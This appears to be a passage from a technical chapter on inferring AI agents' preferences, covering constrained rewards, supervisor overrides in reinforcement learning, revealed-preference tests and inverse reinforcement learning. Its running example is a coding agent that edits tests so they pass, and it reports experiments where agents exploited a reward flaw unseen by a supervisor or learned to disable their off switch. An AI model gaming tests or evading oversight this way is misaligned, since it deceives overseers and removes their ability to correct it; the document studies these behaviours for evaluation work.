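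### Whether a single reward can express a constraint

The designer's reward function stays the same under a cap, but the Lagrangian method trains the agent on a reward that keeps changing. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If so, some fixed reward could do the same job as the changing one.

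Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The ranking must satisfy five axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the requirements of Gintis's model, applied here to lotteries. The other three are:

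- Independence: if X ranks at least as high as Y, this stays true after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

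Temporal γ-indifference is new, and the other four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five if and only if there are a reward r(t) for each step t and a discount factor γ(t) such that the value u of a history that begins with t and continues with h is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

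and lotteries rank by their expected value.

Constrained goals can break independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small environment that has four possible histories, and the coding example also shows how independence can fail. Suppose a goal ranks every lottery within the 20% cap above every lottery outside it, and ranks those within the cap by expected reward. It then ranks "always repair" above "always edit", which breaks the cap. Mixing each of them with a 90% chance of repair reverses this order, so independence fails. The first mixture still always repairs and has an expected reward of 6, while the second edits 10% of the time, which the cap allows, and has an expected reward of 6.4.

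Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst lotteries to be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the best is "edit 20% of the time", the middle is "always repair" and the worst is "always edit". Any mixture that includes even a small share of the worst edits more than 20% of the time, so it ranks below "always repair". The best lottery on its own ranks above "always repair", so no mixture is exactly as good and continuity fails.

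This can be taken as an argument against the reward hypothesis or against constrained goals. Bowling and colleagues say that their result neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis, and that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. The cap in the example seems different in kind from a preference between histories. Each history contains one edit or one repair, and neither breaks the cap, so the cap can apply only to the policy as a whole. Removing an option avoids this problem because a goal in Bowling and colleagues' framework ranks histories without mentioning the environment, and the environment determines which histories are possible. A designer can therefore remove an option without changing the goal.

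Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result in a different way. They show that a single reward function can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several rewards only if that goal amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. "Maximise one reward as long as another reaches a threshold" is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

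This standard is demanding because the reward must rank bad policies correctly as well as good ones. Skalse and Abate note that a reward can always meet the weaker standard of making one chosen policy optimal, provided that the policy neither randomises nor uses memory. A designer who wants no edits at all can therefore get the right optimal policy from a large enough penalty, but one who wants 20% cannot, at least with an agent that simply maximises reward. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

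*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward cannot, in general, express convex MDPs, a class of problems that includes constrained ones. It also shows that such a problem can be recast as a game between one player who picks the policy and another who sets the costs. The Lagrangian method has the same structure, with the multiplier as the second player's move.

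Using a noisy agent is another way around the limitation, but it is fragile. With A at 10 and a softmax temperature of 1, a fixed penalty of about 5.4 gives an editing rate of 20%. If A rises to 12, the rate increases to about 65%.

### Overrides and the learning rule

With an override, the agent chooses an action, but something else, such as a supervisor or a runtime filter, may replace it before it takes effect. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model this with a modified-action Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting pattern of executed actions the empirical policy. If a coding agent keeps trying to edit a test and its supervisor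 always stops it, the edits are in its virtual policy but not in its empirical policy.

The reward function is the same with and without the override. Whether the agent takes the override into account depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose the agent first picks one of two projects. The first offers the familiar choice between an edit for 10 and a repair for 6, but a supervisor catches nine edits in ten and ends the run with a reward of zero. Trying to edit therefore earns 1 on average. The second project simply pays 8. (Discounting makes no difference to the point, so β can be 1 here.)

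Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action is worth. After action a in state s has led to reward R and a new state s′, it moves the estimate towards

$$R + \beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here a is the action that took place. When the supervisor steps in, the agent records the zero reward for "stop", not for "edit". It learns from the few edits that get through that an edit yields 10. Taking the maximum treats the best action in the next state as always available, so the agent values the first project at 10 and picks it over the one that yields 8. It then tries to edit the test and earns 1 on average. More training does not help. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values of the same environment without overrides, as long as every action keeps taking place in every state during training. If the supervisor caught every edit, that condition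 would fail and the agent would never learn what an edit yields.

Sarsa is a related algorithm that replaces Q-learning's maximum with the value of one next action. When actions can be overridden, there are two versions of Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, and it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually takes place next, which in the first project is usually "stop", so it values that project at 1 and picks the other. If it ends up in the first project anyway, it still tries to edit, because it values an edit that goes through at 10. It accounts for overrides in later steps but not in the current one. In some environments, it has no stable solution to converge to.

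Evolution strategies instead try out variations of a whole policy and keep those with higher total reward, without estimating the value of single actions. An override's effect on the total therefore influences which policies are kept. In the example, such a method would pick the project that yields 8. If only the first project were available, it would learn to repair.

Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on what its objective assumes about the next action. Earlier experiments had suggested that it depends on whether the algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores overrides.

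Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a small environment with a flaw in its reward function. The agent could do a task in simulation, where nobody supervised it, or for real, where a supervisor would abort the run on signs that the policy exploited the flaw. The agent received a reward of 2 for doing the real task as intended and 3 for exploiting it, and lost 3 if the run was aborted. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit it, and the supervisor kept aborting their runs. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1, less than the 2 it would have received for doing the real task as intended. Evolution strategies earned the most, with a policy that exploited the real task without causing the supervisor to abort the run. The results were the same in all 100 training runs.

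Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught are preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. Their preferences are also easier for an evaluator to infer. When an agent's learning rule ignores overrides, its attempted actions show what it would do without them, so a log of attempts is better evidence of its preferences than a log of results. This doesn't hold if the learning rule accounts for the supervisor, because the attempts then depend on the supervision.

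Ignoring overrides is not always desirable. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later actions would then be random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa drank it because they didn't account for how often their later choices would be overridden. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided it. In a third test, where a supervisor could interrupt the agent, the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents left their off switch alone, while the Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies agents learned to disable it.

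A designer can change which case applies by changing what the algorithm records. If Q-learning records the action the agent attempted instead of the one that took place, the override becomes part of the transition law. The agent then learns that trying to edit yields 1, and switches to repair. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "shield" for a module that blocks or alters unsafe actions. When an agent has a shield, the book advises training the agent's value estimates on the executed action and not only on the proposed one.

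The algorithms in these experiments are much simpler than the ones that train language models. Training that scores a complete run and makes the commands in successful runs more likely seems closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, because any effect an override has on the final score also affects the model's training. Langlois and Everitt did not test this, and the result may depend on whether the runtime logs the command the model wrote or the one that replaced it.

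Later work has studied how overrides affect agents with continuous actions and agents with memory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent learns an unsafe policy that is harmless only while the filter is there, or build the filter into the policy and train through it. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, the optimal values are the same either way. Both versions suffer from a problem the paper calls action aliasing. If a filter limits steering to 10 degrees, attempts at 15 and at 80 degrees both come out as 10 and earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to favour one over the other. An evaluator should therefore not infer from an attempt at 80 that the agent prefers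 sharp turns.

A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. This gives the agent a reason to propose safe actions itself, but it also changes the reward function, so the agent is now subject to both an override and a penalty. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment, but with suitable remedies the first version matched or beat the second in a range of test environments.

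*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action model to agents that see only part of their surroundings and rely on memory. In its simulations, a supervisor sometimes took temporary control of a drone from its navigation policy. During the override, the drone's memory kept updating on the results of manoeuvres that the policy had not chosen. After the policy regained control, the memory held less usable information about the task and the drone collided more often. The best of three redesigned memories cut these collisions by 74% compared with the standard one, without making uninterrupted flights worse.

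The interruption didn't change the drone's reward function, and the extra collisions came from its altered memory. A coding agent could go wrong in a similar way if its log contains commands that a supervisor substituted for its own. If the agent edits a test right after an override, the evaluator can remove the supervisor's commands from the log and rerun the agent from the same point to see whether it still makes the edit.

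## What choices from known sets of options reveal

When an evaluator knows what an agent could have done, each choice is also evidence about the options the agent rejected. The economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer behaviour on this idea in 1938. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say that the first bundle is revealed preferred to the second. According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Samuelson hoped to replace subjective preferences in economics, which were suspect in the 1930s because nobody can observe them, with a requirement that observable choices be consistent.

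When an agent chooses from short menus, the weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if it picks one option while a second is available, it never picks only the second from any menu that contains both. A coding agent breaks the axiom if it repairs the program when it could also edit the test or ask a person, but edits the test when asking a person is no longer an option. An agent that satisfies the axiom on every menu chooses as if it had a single complete and transitive ranking.

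An agent's choices between pairs of options can satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference even when no ranking fits them. Suppose the agent picks repair over edit, edit over ask, and ask over repair. It satisfies the axiom so far because it hasn't reversed any choice, but these choices form a cycle. If the evaluator then offers all three options together, whatever the agent picks will contradict one of its earlier choices.

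### Budgets and the generalised axiom

A choice from a budget tells an evaluator more than a choice from a menu of three, because the agent passes over many more alternatives. Suppose the coding agent has 10 minutes to divide between repair attempts and questions to a person, and the evaluator sets how many minutes each one takes. The 10 minutes correspond to a consumer's income, and the minutes per attempt or question correspond to prices. In the first run, an attempt takes 1 minute and a question takes 2, and the agent makes 2 attempts and asks 4 questions. In the second run, an attempt takes 2 minutes and a question takes 1, and the agent makes 4 attempts and asks 2 questions.

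The agent uses all 10 minutes in both runs. In the first run, the bundle (4, 2) would have taken only 8 minutes. The agent could have had it and something more, so if more is always better, the agent must rank (2, 4) strictly above (4, 2). In the second run, (2, 4) would have taken only 8 minutes, so by the same reasoning the agent must rank (4, 2) strictly above (2, 4).

The general test looks for longer chains of this kind. Write xᵗ for the bundle an agent buys at prices pᵗ, and p·x for what bundle x costs at prices p. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define the two relations as follows:

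- xᵗ is revealed preferred to y, written xᵗ R y, if pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·y.
- xᵗ is strictly revealed preferred to y, written xᵗ P y, if pᵗ·xᵗ > pᵗ·y.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, says that there is no sequence of purchases with

$$x^{t_1} \, R \, x^{t_2} \, R \, \dots \, R \, x^{t_K} \quad \text{and} \quad x^{t_K} \, P \, x^{t_1}.$$

The coding agent's two choices form the shortest possible sequence of this kind, so they violate GARP. If it had chosen (4, 3) in the first run and (3, 4) in the second, it would have satisfied GARP. Each of these bundles takes 10 minutes in the run where it is chosen and 11 in the other, so each exceeded the agent's time limit when it chose the other.

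In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies for a finite set of purchases. His theorem states that the following are equivalent:

1. Some preference ranking explains every purchase, and under it every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close by.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

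$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase.

A ranking or function "explains" a purchase if it puts no affordable bundle above the one the agent bought. The third condition is the practical one, because a computer can check it quickly by linear programming. One can read uᵗ as the utility of the bundle bought in run t and λᵗ as what an extra minute was worth. For the conflicting purchases, the inequalities are u² ≤ u¹ − 2λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 2λ², where the raised numbers label the runs. Each bundle would have to be worth less than the other, which is impossible. For (4, 3) and (3, 4) they are u² ≤ u¹ + λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² + λ². Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies them, and Afriat's construction then gives a utility function that fits both purchases. For a attempts and b questions,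 it is

$$U(a,b) = \min(a + 2b,\; 2a + b) - 10.$$

The theorem has to assume that the agent always wants more of something. Otherwise, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function would explain any purchases, just as a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. The assumption may fail for an AI agent, which may not care how it spends spare minutes. The theory also assumes that goods are divisible. If attempts and questions come only in whole units, the agent may have no good use for two leftover minutes, and even a perfect maximiser can violate GARP.

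The size of a violation matters too. Afriat's efficiency index measures it by counting a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the purchases pass this weaker test. In the example, each rejected bundle would have taken 8 of the 10 minutes the agent used. At any e above 0.8, both strict preferences remain and the purchases conflict. At 0.8, neither strict preference remains, so the index is 0.8. A utility function can then explain the agent's rejection of every bundle that would have taken less than 8 minutes, but not of all those that would have taken between 8 and 10.

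Researchers often tolerate small violations, for example by accepting an index of at least 0.95. This tolerance affects how many subjects count as consistent. Gintis reports that 98% of subjects chose consistently in Andreoni and Miller's experiment on giving money to strangers. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) finds that 9% of those subjects violated GARP, but only 2% had an index below 0.95.

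### How hard the test is to pass

Passing a consistency test means little if the agent could hardly have failed it. Suppose the evaluator had given the agent 25 minutes in the second run instead of 10. The agent could have chosen any bundle available in the first run and had time left over, but no bundle that uses the full 25 minutes would have been available in the first run. Whatever the agent chose, its second choice would be revealed preferred to its first, and never the reverse. Budgets that don't cross therefore cannot expose an inconsistency. Yearly data on household spending can come close to this, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

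Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed a measure of how demanding a set of budgets is. Imaginary consumers pick a point on each budget line uniformly at random, and the power of the test is the share of them who violate GARP. In the coding example, the two 10-minute budgets cross where the agent buys 3⅓ of each good. The choices conflict only if the agent buys fewer than 3⅓ attempts in the first run and fewer than 3⅓ questions in the second. Each condition covers a third of its budget line, so a random chooser violates GARP only 1 time in 9. If the evaluator repeats each budget five times, about 75% of random choosers violate it.

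A well-chosen third budget can make the test stricter. Suppose the agent has chosen (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the evaluator now gives it 7 minutes, with each unit of either good taking 1 minute. That is just enough time for either earlier bundle. If the agent now makes more than 4 attempts, it contradicts the first run, where its new bundle would have taken under 10 minutes but it chose (4, 3) instead. If it makes fewer than 3, it contradicts the second run in the same way. Only choices with 3 to 4 attempts pass, and a random chooser who spends all 7 minutes makes one of those 1 time in 7.

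Setting each new budget so that the previous bundle is just affordable does not always make a test better at detecting random choice. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) simulated this design with 10 goods and 20 budgets. They found that 97% of random choosers passed, compared with 77% when the budgets did not depend on earlier choices. When relative prices vary widely, the adjustment can move a new budget so far inward or outward that it crosses the others less.

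Crawford and Tian's main result is that the test loses power as the number of goods grows. For a fixed number of budgets, and as long as prices keep varying without becoming extreme, the share of possible behaviour that passes approaches 100% exponentially fast. A violation requires a cycle of comparisons, and in at least one of them the agent could afford a bundle at prices that were higher on average across the goods. This requires the bundle to contain relatively more of the goods whose prices were relatively low. Someone who spreads money at random over many goods almost never favours those goods enough. In simulations with price variation matched to supermarket data, more than 90% of random choosers passed a test with 10 budgets and 9 goods.

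Additional assumptions restore some of the test's power to detect random choices. If we assume the agent evaluates groups of goods separately, its purchases must pass the consistency test within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, Crawford and Tian find that 99.96% of random choosers pass the ordinary test, but at most 7% pass the stricter one when the goods form six groups of four. However, an agent that fails the stricter test may still have consistent preferences that do not divide into those groups.

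Power also matters when interpreting the experiments on people. Andreoni and colleagues calculate that 75% of random choosers would have violated GARP in the giving experiment and 91% in a second experiment, on gambles. Among the real subjects, 9% and 44% did. One measure that accounts for this is the subjects' pass rate minus that of random choosers. It is 66 percentage points for the giving experiment and 47 for the gambles, so the subjects did better than chance in both. Researchers have also given the test to language models, and *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports a power of 99.9% for its budgets.

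A random chooser may be the wrong comparison. If budgets cross in a region where nobody wants to buy, random choosers will produce violations there but real subjects will not, even if they have no consistent preferences. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also create artificial subjects by drawing a choice for each budget from those that real subjects made on it. In one of their illustrations, two pairs of subjects face the same two budgets, on which about 12% of random choosers would produce a violation. Artificial subjects drawn from the first pair's choices produce one 25% of the time, while those drawn from the second pair's choices never do. An evaluator could create artificial subjects in the same way from the choices of several coding agents.

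The usual test also assumes utility maximisation by default and rejects it only when it finds a violation. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that a consumer behaves randomly, and concludes that she approximately maximises utility only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. A single pass with the two 10-minute budgets could not meet this standard, because random choosers pass 8 times in 9.

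### When the menu changes what an option means

All these tests assume that an option stays the same when the rest of the menu changes. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejects this assumption in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

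*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes a well-known example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and she takes nothing because she wants to behave decently. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her choice between the same apple and nothing depends on whether a second apple is there. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, but there is nothing odd about her behaviour. A coding agent could follow a similar pattern if it deletes one of two duplicate tests for a function but leaves a function's only test alone.

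In Sen's second example, the menu provides information. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than staying at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the same person stays at home, because the extra option has changed what they believe about the house. Similarly, a coding agent might edit a test when its only options are to edit the test or repair the program, but repair the program once it can also ask a person, because the new option suggests that somebody is paying attention. The flag in Zhong and colleagues' experiment may have worked partly this way.

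The evaluator needs to handle the two examples differently. In the tea example, the guest chooses between invitations but cares about what may follow from them. The menu can change her beliefs about those consequences without changing her preferences, so the evaluator needs a model of her beliefs. In the apple example, her beliefs about the apple stay the same, and a rule of politeness changes her choice.

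Bossert and Suzumura treat such a rule as a further constraint. They list which options the rule forbids on each menu, and require the chosen option to rank at least as high as every permitted option on that menu. Politeness forbids taking the last apple, so leaving it reveals nothing about how much the guest likes apples. Taking one of two apples reveals that she ranks an apple at least as high as nothing, so the two choices no longer conflict.

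This attributes her restraint to her constraints instead of her preferences. That is right if someone else imposes the rule and she would follow it whatever she wanted. But if she follows it because she cares about the other guests, this description hides the preference an observer would most like to know about. Similarly, when a coding agent doesn't delete the only test of a function, its prompt may forbid the deletion, or the agent may itself prefer not to leave code untested.

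The method also needs independent evidence of what the norm is. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on norms so that they can represent any norm, though they do not claim that every norm is reasonable. An observer who is free to invent the norm after seeing the choices can say that it forbade everything except what the agent did, which makes any pattern of choices consistent.

### Describing options more finely

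Another reply is to redescribe the options and leave the constraints alone. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, so someone can prefer taking one of two apples to having nothing, and prefer having nothing to taking the last apple, without reversing any preference. Likewise, "deleting the only test of a function" and "deleting a duplicate" are different options for the coding agent. On this view, Sen's examples show only that the original descriptions left out something the chooser cares about.

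But the same method can remove any inconsistency. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If we distinguish "x when the alternative is y" from "x when the alternative is z", Jack prefers the first to y, y to z, and z to the second, which is a transitive ranking of four options. Every choice is made from some menu at some time, so an observer can always find a difference like this, and the requirement of consistency no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

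The new description doesn't change what happens to Jack. If he starts with z, he will pay a small fee to exchange it for y, another to exchange y for x, and a third to exchange x for z. He then has z again and has paid three fees. Philosophers call this a money pump and use it to argue that preferences ought to be transitive. A defender of the finer description can say that Jack got something he wanted at each step, but an evaluator whose coding agent keeps undoing and redoing the same change still has a reason to call that behavior a fault.

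The philosopher John Broome has proposed limiting fine descriptions by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could rationally lead someone to prefer one of them. Being the last apple counts as such a difference because it is reasonable to care about leaving something for other guests, but "being offered alongside z" does not count unless someone can say why it should matter. The rule prevents triviality, but it relies on a theory of which preferences are rational, so Broome concedes Sen's main point that the observer needs something besides the choices.

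Broome's rule is also awkward for AI agents, which may respond to features that no reasonable person would care about. If a coding agent edits tests only when their names begin with a capital letter, the rule treats the two kinds of test as the same, so the agent counts as inconsistent. An evaluator who wants to predict the agent would do better to include the capital letter. For that purpose, it seems more useful to list the relevant features before the experiment and add a new one only if it also predicts choices in new runs. The evaluator would add "this is the function's only test" if the agent also spared such tests in other programs, but would not add a feature that explains only one run.

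### What a fitting utility function shows

If an agent passes a demanding test on a suitable description of its options, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits its choices, and that function can be useful for prediction. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) shows that when budgets are drawn at random and an agent's purchases change fairly smoothly with prices, any model that fits enough observed purchases must come close to the agent's true choice behaviour. The same result shows that a pass on sparse data means little, since models that differ greatly from the truth may also fit.

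Even a good fit leaves parts of the ranking open. In the example with (4, 3) and (3, 4), Afriat's inequalities hold whether the first bundle is worth half a unit more than the second or half a unit less, so the purchases do not determine which one the agent would choose if both were available. They also reveal nothing about options the agent never had, and consistent choices do not show that the evaluator listed the options correctly. If an agent cannot edit the test, or has never noticed that it could, its choices will fit a ranking that puts editing last.

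A utility function that fits an agent's choices also does not show that anything like that function produced them. Suppose a programmer replaces the coding agent with a one-line script that always spends 40% of its minutes on repair attempts and 60% on questions. However many minutes each attempt or question takes, the script's choices maximise the utility function a⁰·⁴b⁰·⁶, where a is the number of repair attempts and b the number of questions. It therefore passes every GARP test, however powerful, even though it contains no ranking of bundles and makes no comparisons. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues more generally that consistent choices establish only that someone acts as if maximising a certain ranking, and that this ranking cannot serve every purpose for which economists need preferences.

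People have preferences about things they cannot choose. The chapter's example is Darcy's proposal to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*. Whether he proposes depends on how much he wants her to accept and how much he would mind a refusal, but only she can choose the answer. Similarly, whether a coding agent asks a person for help may depend on how it ranks a useful answer against an instruction to abandon the task, though it cannot choose which one it gets. An evaluator can infer this ranking only by combining the agent's decision to ask with an assumption about which answer the agent expects.

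Some economists reply that preferences are about what an agent would choose if it had the option. But *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* objects that hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than preferences, and that predicting them still requires knowing the agent's beliefs. Samuelson's plan to do without unobservable states then fails. The first objection is weaker for software agents, because an evaluator can restart the agent with a new menu and observe many choices that would otherwise be hypothetical. The second still applies, because the restarted agent also has beliefs about what the new options lead to.

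The evaluator can use those beliefs to distinguish the script from an agent that asks questions to get useful answers. The evaluator can keep the minutes and prices fixed and truthfully tell the agent that the person on duty has never seen the program. An agent that wants useful answers should then ask fewer questions, while the script will still spend 60% of its time on them.

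## Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

When a coding agent asks a person a question, the reward usually comes later, such as when a hint in the answer makes the repair work. An evaluator watching it therefore has to work out which step the reward belongs to. This is a problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would produce an observed policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000, though engineers had studied a similar question about control systems in the 1960s.

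Sometimes any reward function that reproduces the observed behaviour is good enough. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter reward function for travellers' route preferences. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Most roads stay where they are, so such a function mainly has to work in conditions like those in the data. But people who evaluate AI agents often want to predict what an agent will do after its environment has changed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this requires finding the agent's actual reward function, rather than just any function that fits.

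### Why one environment leaves the reward open

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. Door 1 leads to room X and door 2 to room Y, and the run ends after one step in the room. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent usually takes door 1.

One hypothesis is that the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in room X, which is worth 0.9 in the hall because it comes a step later. Another is that the agent gets a reward of 0.9 for using door 1 and nothing for being in the room. Under both hypotheses, door 1 is worth 0.9 and door 2 is worth 0. At a softmax temperature of 1, both predict that the agent takes door 1 in 71% of runs, so no number of further runs would distinguish them.

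Now suppose the evaluator swaps the rooms and the agent knows it. If the agent wants to be in room X, it should take door 2 in 71% of runs. If it likes using door 1, it should take door 1 just as often as before. The same problem arises when a coding agent edits a test and the tests then pass, because the agent may value the pass or the editing. The evaluator could restore the original test before the final check and tell the agent in advance. An agent that wants the pass would then have no reason to edit the test.

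The door example is a case of potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number η(s) for each state s, and add the following to the reward for taking action a in state s:

$$\eta(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\eta(s').$$

Optimal behaviour stays the same. In a run that starts in state s₀ and moves to s₁ and then s₂, the first step adds η(s₀) − βη(s₁) on average. The second adds η(s₁) − βη(s₂), but discounting multiplies this by β, so its first term cancels what the first step subtracted. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only η(s₀). Every policy starts from the same state, so each gains the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Setting η to −1 for room X and to 0 everywhere else turns the first hypothesis about the doors into the second. It subtracts 1 from the reward for being in room X and adds 0.9 to the reward for the door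 that leads there.

The shaping term contains the transition law p, so the two hypotheses predict different behaviour when the rooms move. Door 1 received the extra 0.9 only because it led to room X. Ng and his co-authors let the reward depend on the next state as well, so the extra 0.9 is attached to entering room X, whichever door leads there. This kind of shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment. But if an evaluator writes the reward as a function of state and action alone, two reward functions can imply the same optimal behaviour under one transition law and different behaviour under another.

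For an agent that follows the softmax rule, Cao and colleagues prove that shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in a single environment. Take the policy π and temperature σ, and pick any number v(s) for each state. The reward function

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

then produces exactly the policy π, and every reward function that produces π has this form. The numbers v(s) turn out to be the values of the states, about which the policy alone provides no information. Counting shows what is missing. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards to find. The five probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, and the 10 values v(s) make up the difference.

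Setting v to 0 everywhere gives a reward of σ log π(a|s), which Rawat and Rust call a trivial estimator. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but it implies that the agent likes each action in proportion to the logarithm of how often it takes that action, and does not care what happens afterwards. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

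An agent that chooses without noise reveals even less. If it always takes door 1, the observer learns that door 1 is at least as good as door 2, but not how much better it is, if at all.

### Observing the agent in several environments

Swapping the rooms is an example of a more general remedy. Cao and colleagues consider an evaluator who observes softmax agents with the same reward function in two environments, which have the same states and actions but different transition laws or discount factors. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from a constant added to every reward. Adding such a constant doesn't change behaviour.

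"Enough" has an exact meaning here. No shaping term should be able to hide in both environments at once, unless it only adds a constant. Write p and β for the transition law and discount factor of the first environment, and p̃ and β̃ for those of the second. Whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

$$w(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\beta} \sum_{s'} \tilde{p}(s'|s,a)\,\tilde{w}(s')$$

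for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator knows both policies, both transition laws, both discount factors and the temperature. Every action has to be available to the agent, so constraints that bind need separate treatment.

The two arrangements of the rooms don't quite meet this condition. Suppose the agent gets an extra reward of 5 for being in either room. It enters exactly one room in every run, before and after the swap, so its behaviour doesn't change. The swap does show how much of the agent's preference between the options comes from the doors and how much from the rooms, even when both matter. If the agent uses each door half the time after the swap, it values using door 1 by 0.45 more than using the other door, and being in room X by 0.5 more than being in the other room. But the evaluator still doesn't know how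 much the agent values being in a room rather than outside, which will matter once a third door leads outside.

Environments that differ only slightly help little, even when they meet the condition. Suppose that instead of swapping the rooms, the evaluator makes each door lead to the wrong room 1% of the time. An agent that wants room X should then take door 1 in 70.7% of runs, and an agent that likes door 1 should take it in 71.1%. The evaluator would need about 60,000 runs for that gap to reach two standard errors. After a full swap, the predictions are 29% and 71%, and a few dozen runs are enough. Cao and colleagues express this as a requirement that the equations be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policy don't cause large errors in the reward.

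They also tried the method on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, their program found reward functions that reproduced the policy almost exactly but were wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

An evaluator can rarely change how patient an agent is, but a deadline can have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues (2021) on runs of fixed length. If the reward for each action stays the same during the run and the evaluator knows the reward at the end, one environment can be enough to find the reward up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state, and its actions must lead it along sufficiently varied paths. The method works because behaviour changes as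 the end approaches. If the run stops as soon as the agent goes through a door, an agent that wants to spend time in room X has no reason to favour door 1 and should take it half the time. An agent that likes door 1 itself should still take it in 71% of runs. With a coding agent, the evaluator could check whether it still edits a test on its last turn when it knows that nobody will run the tests afterwards.

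Another shortcut is to assume that rewards depend only on states, not on actions. This rules out a reward for using a door, so one environment may be enough. But the evaluator probably wants to find out whether the coding agent minds editing a test or only minds what the edit leads to, and this assumption would settle that question in advance.

### Choosing the environments

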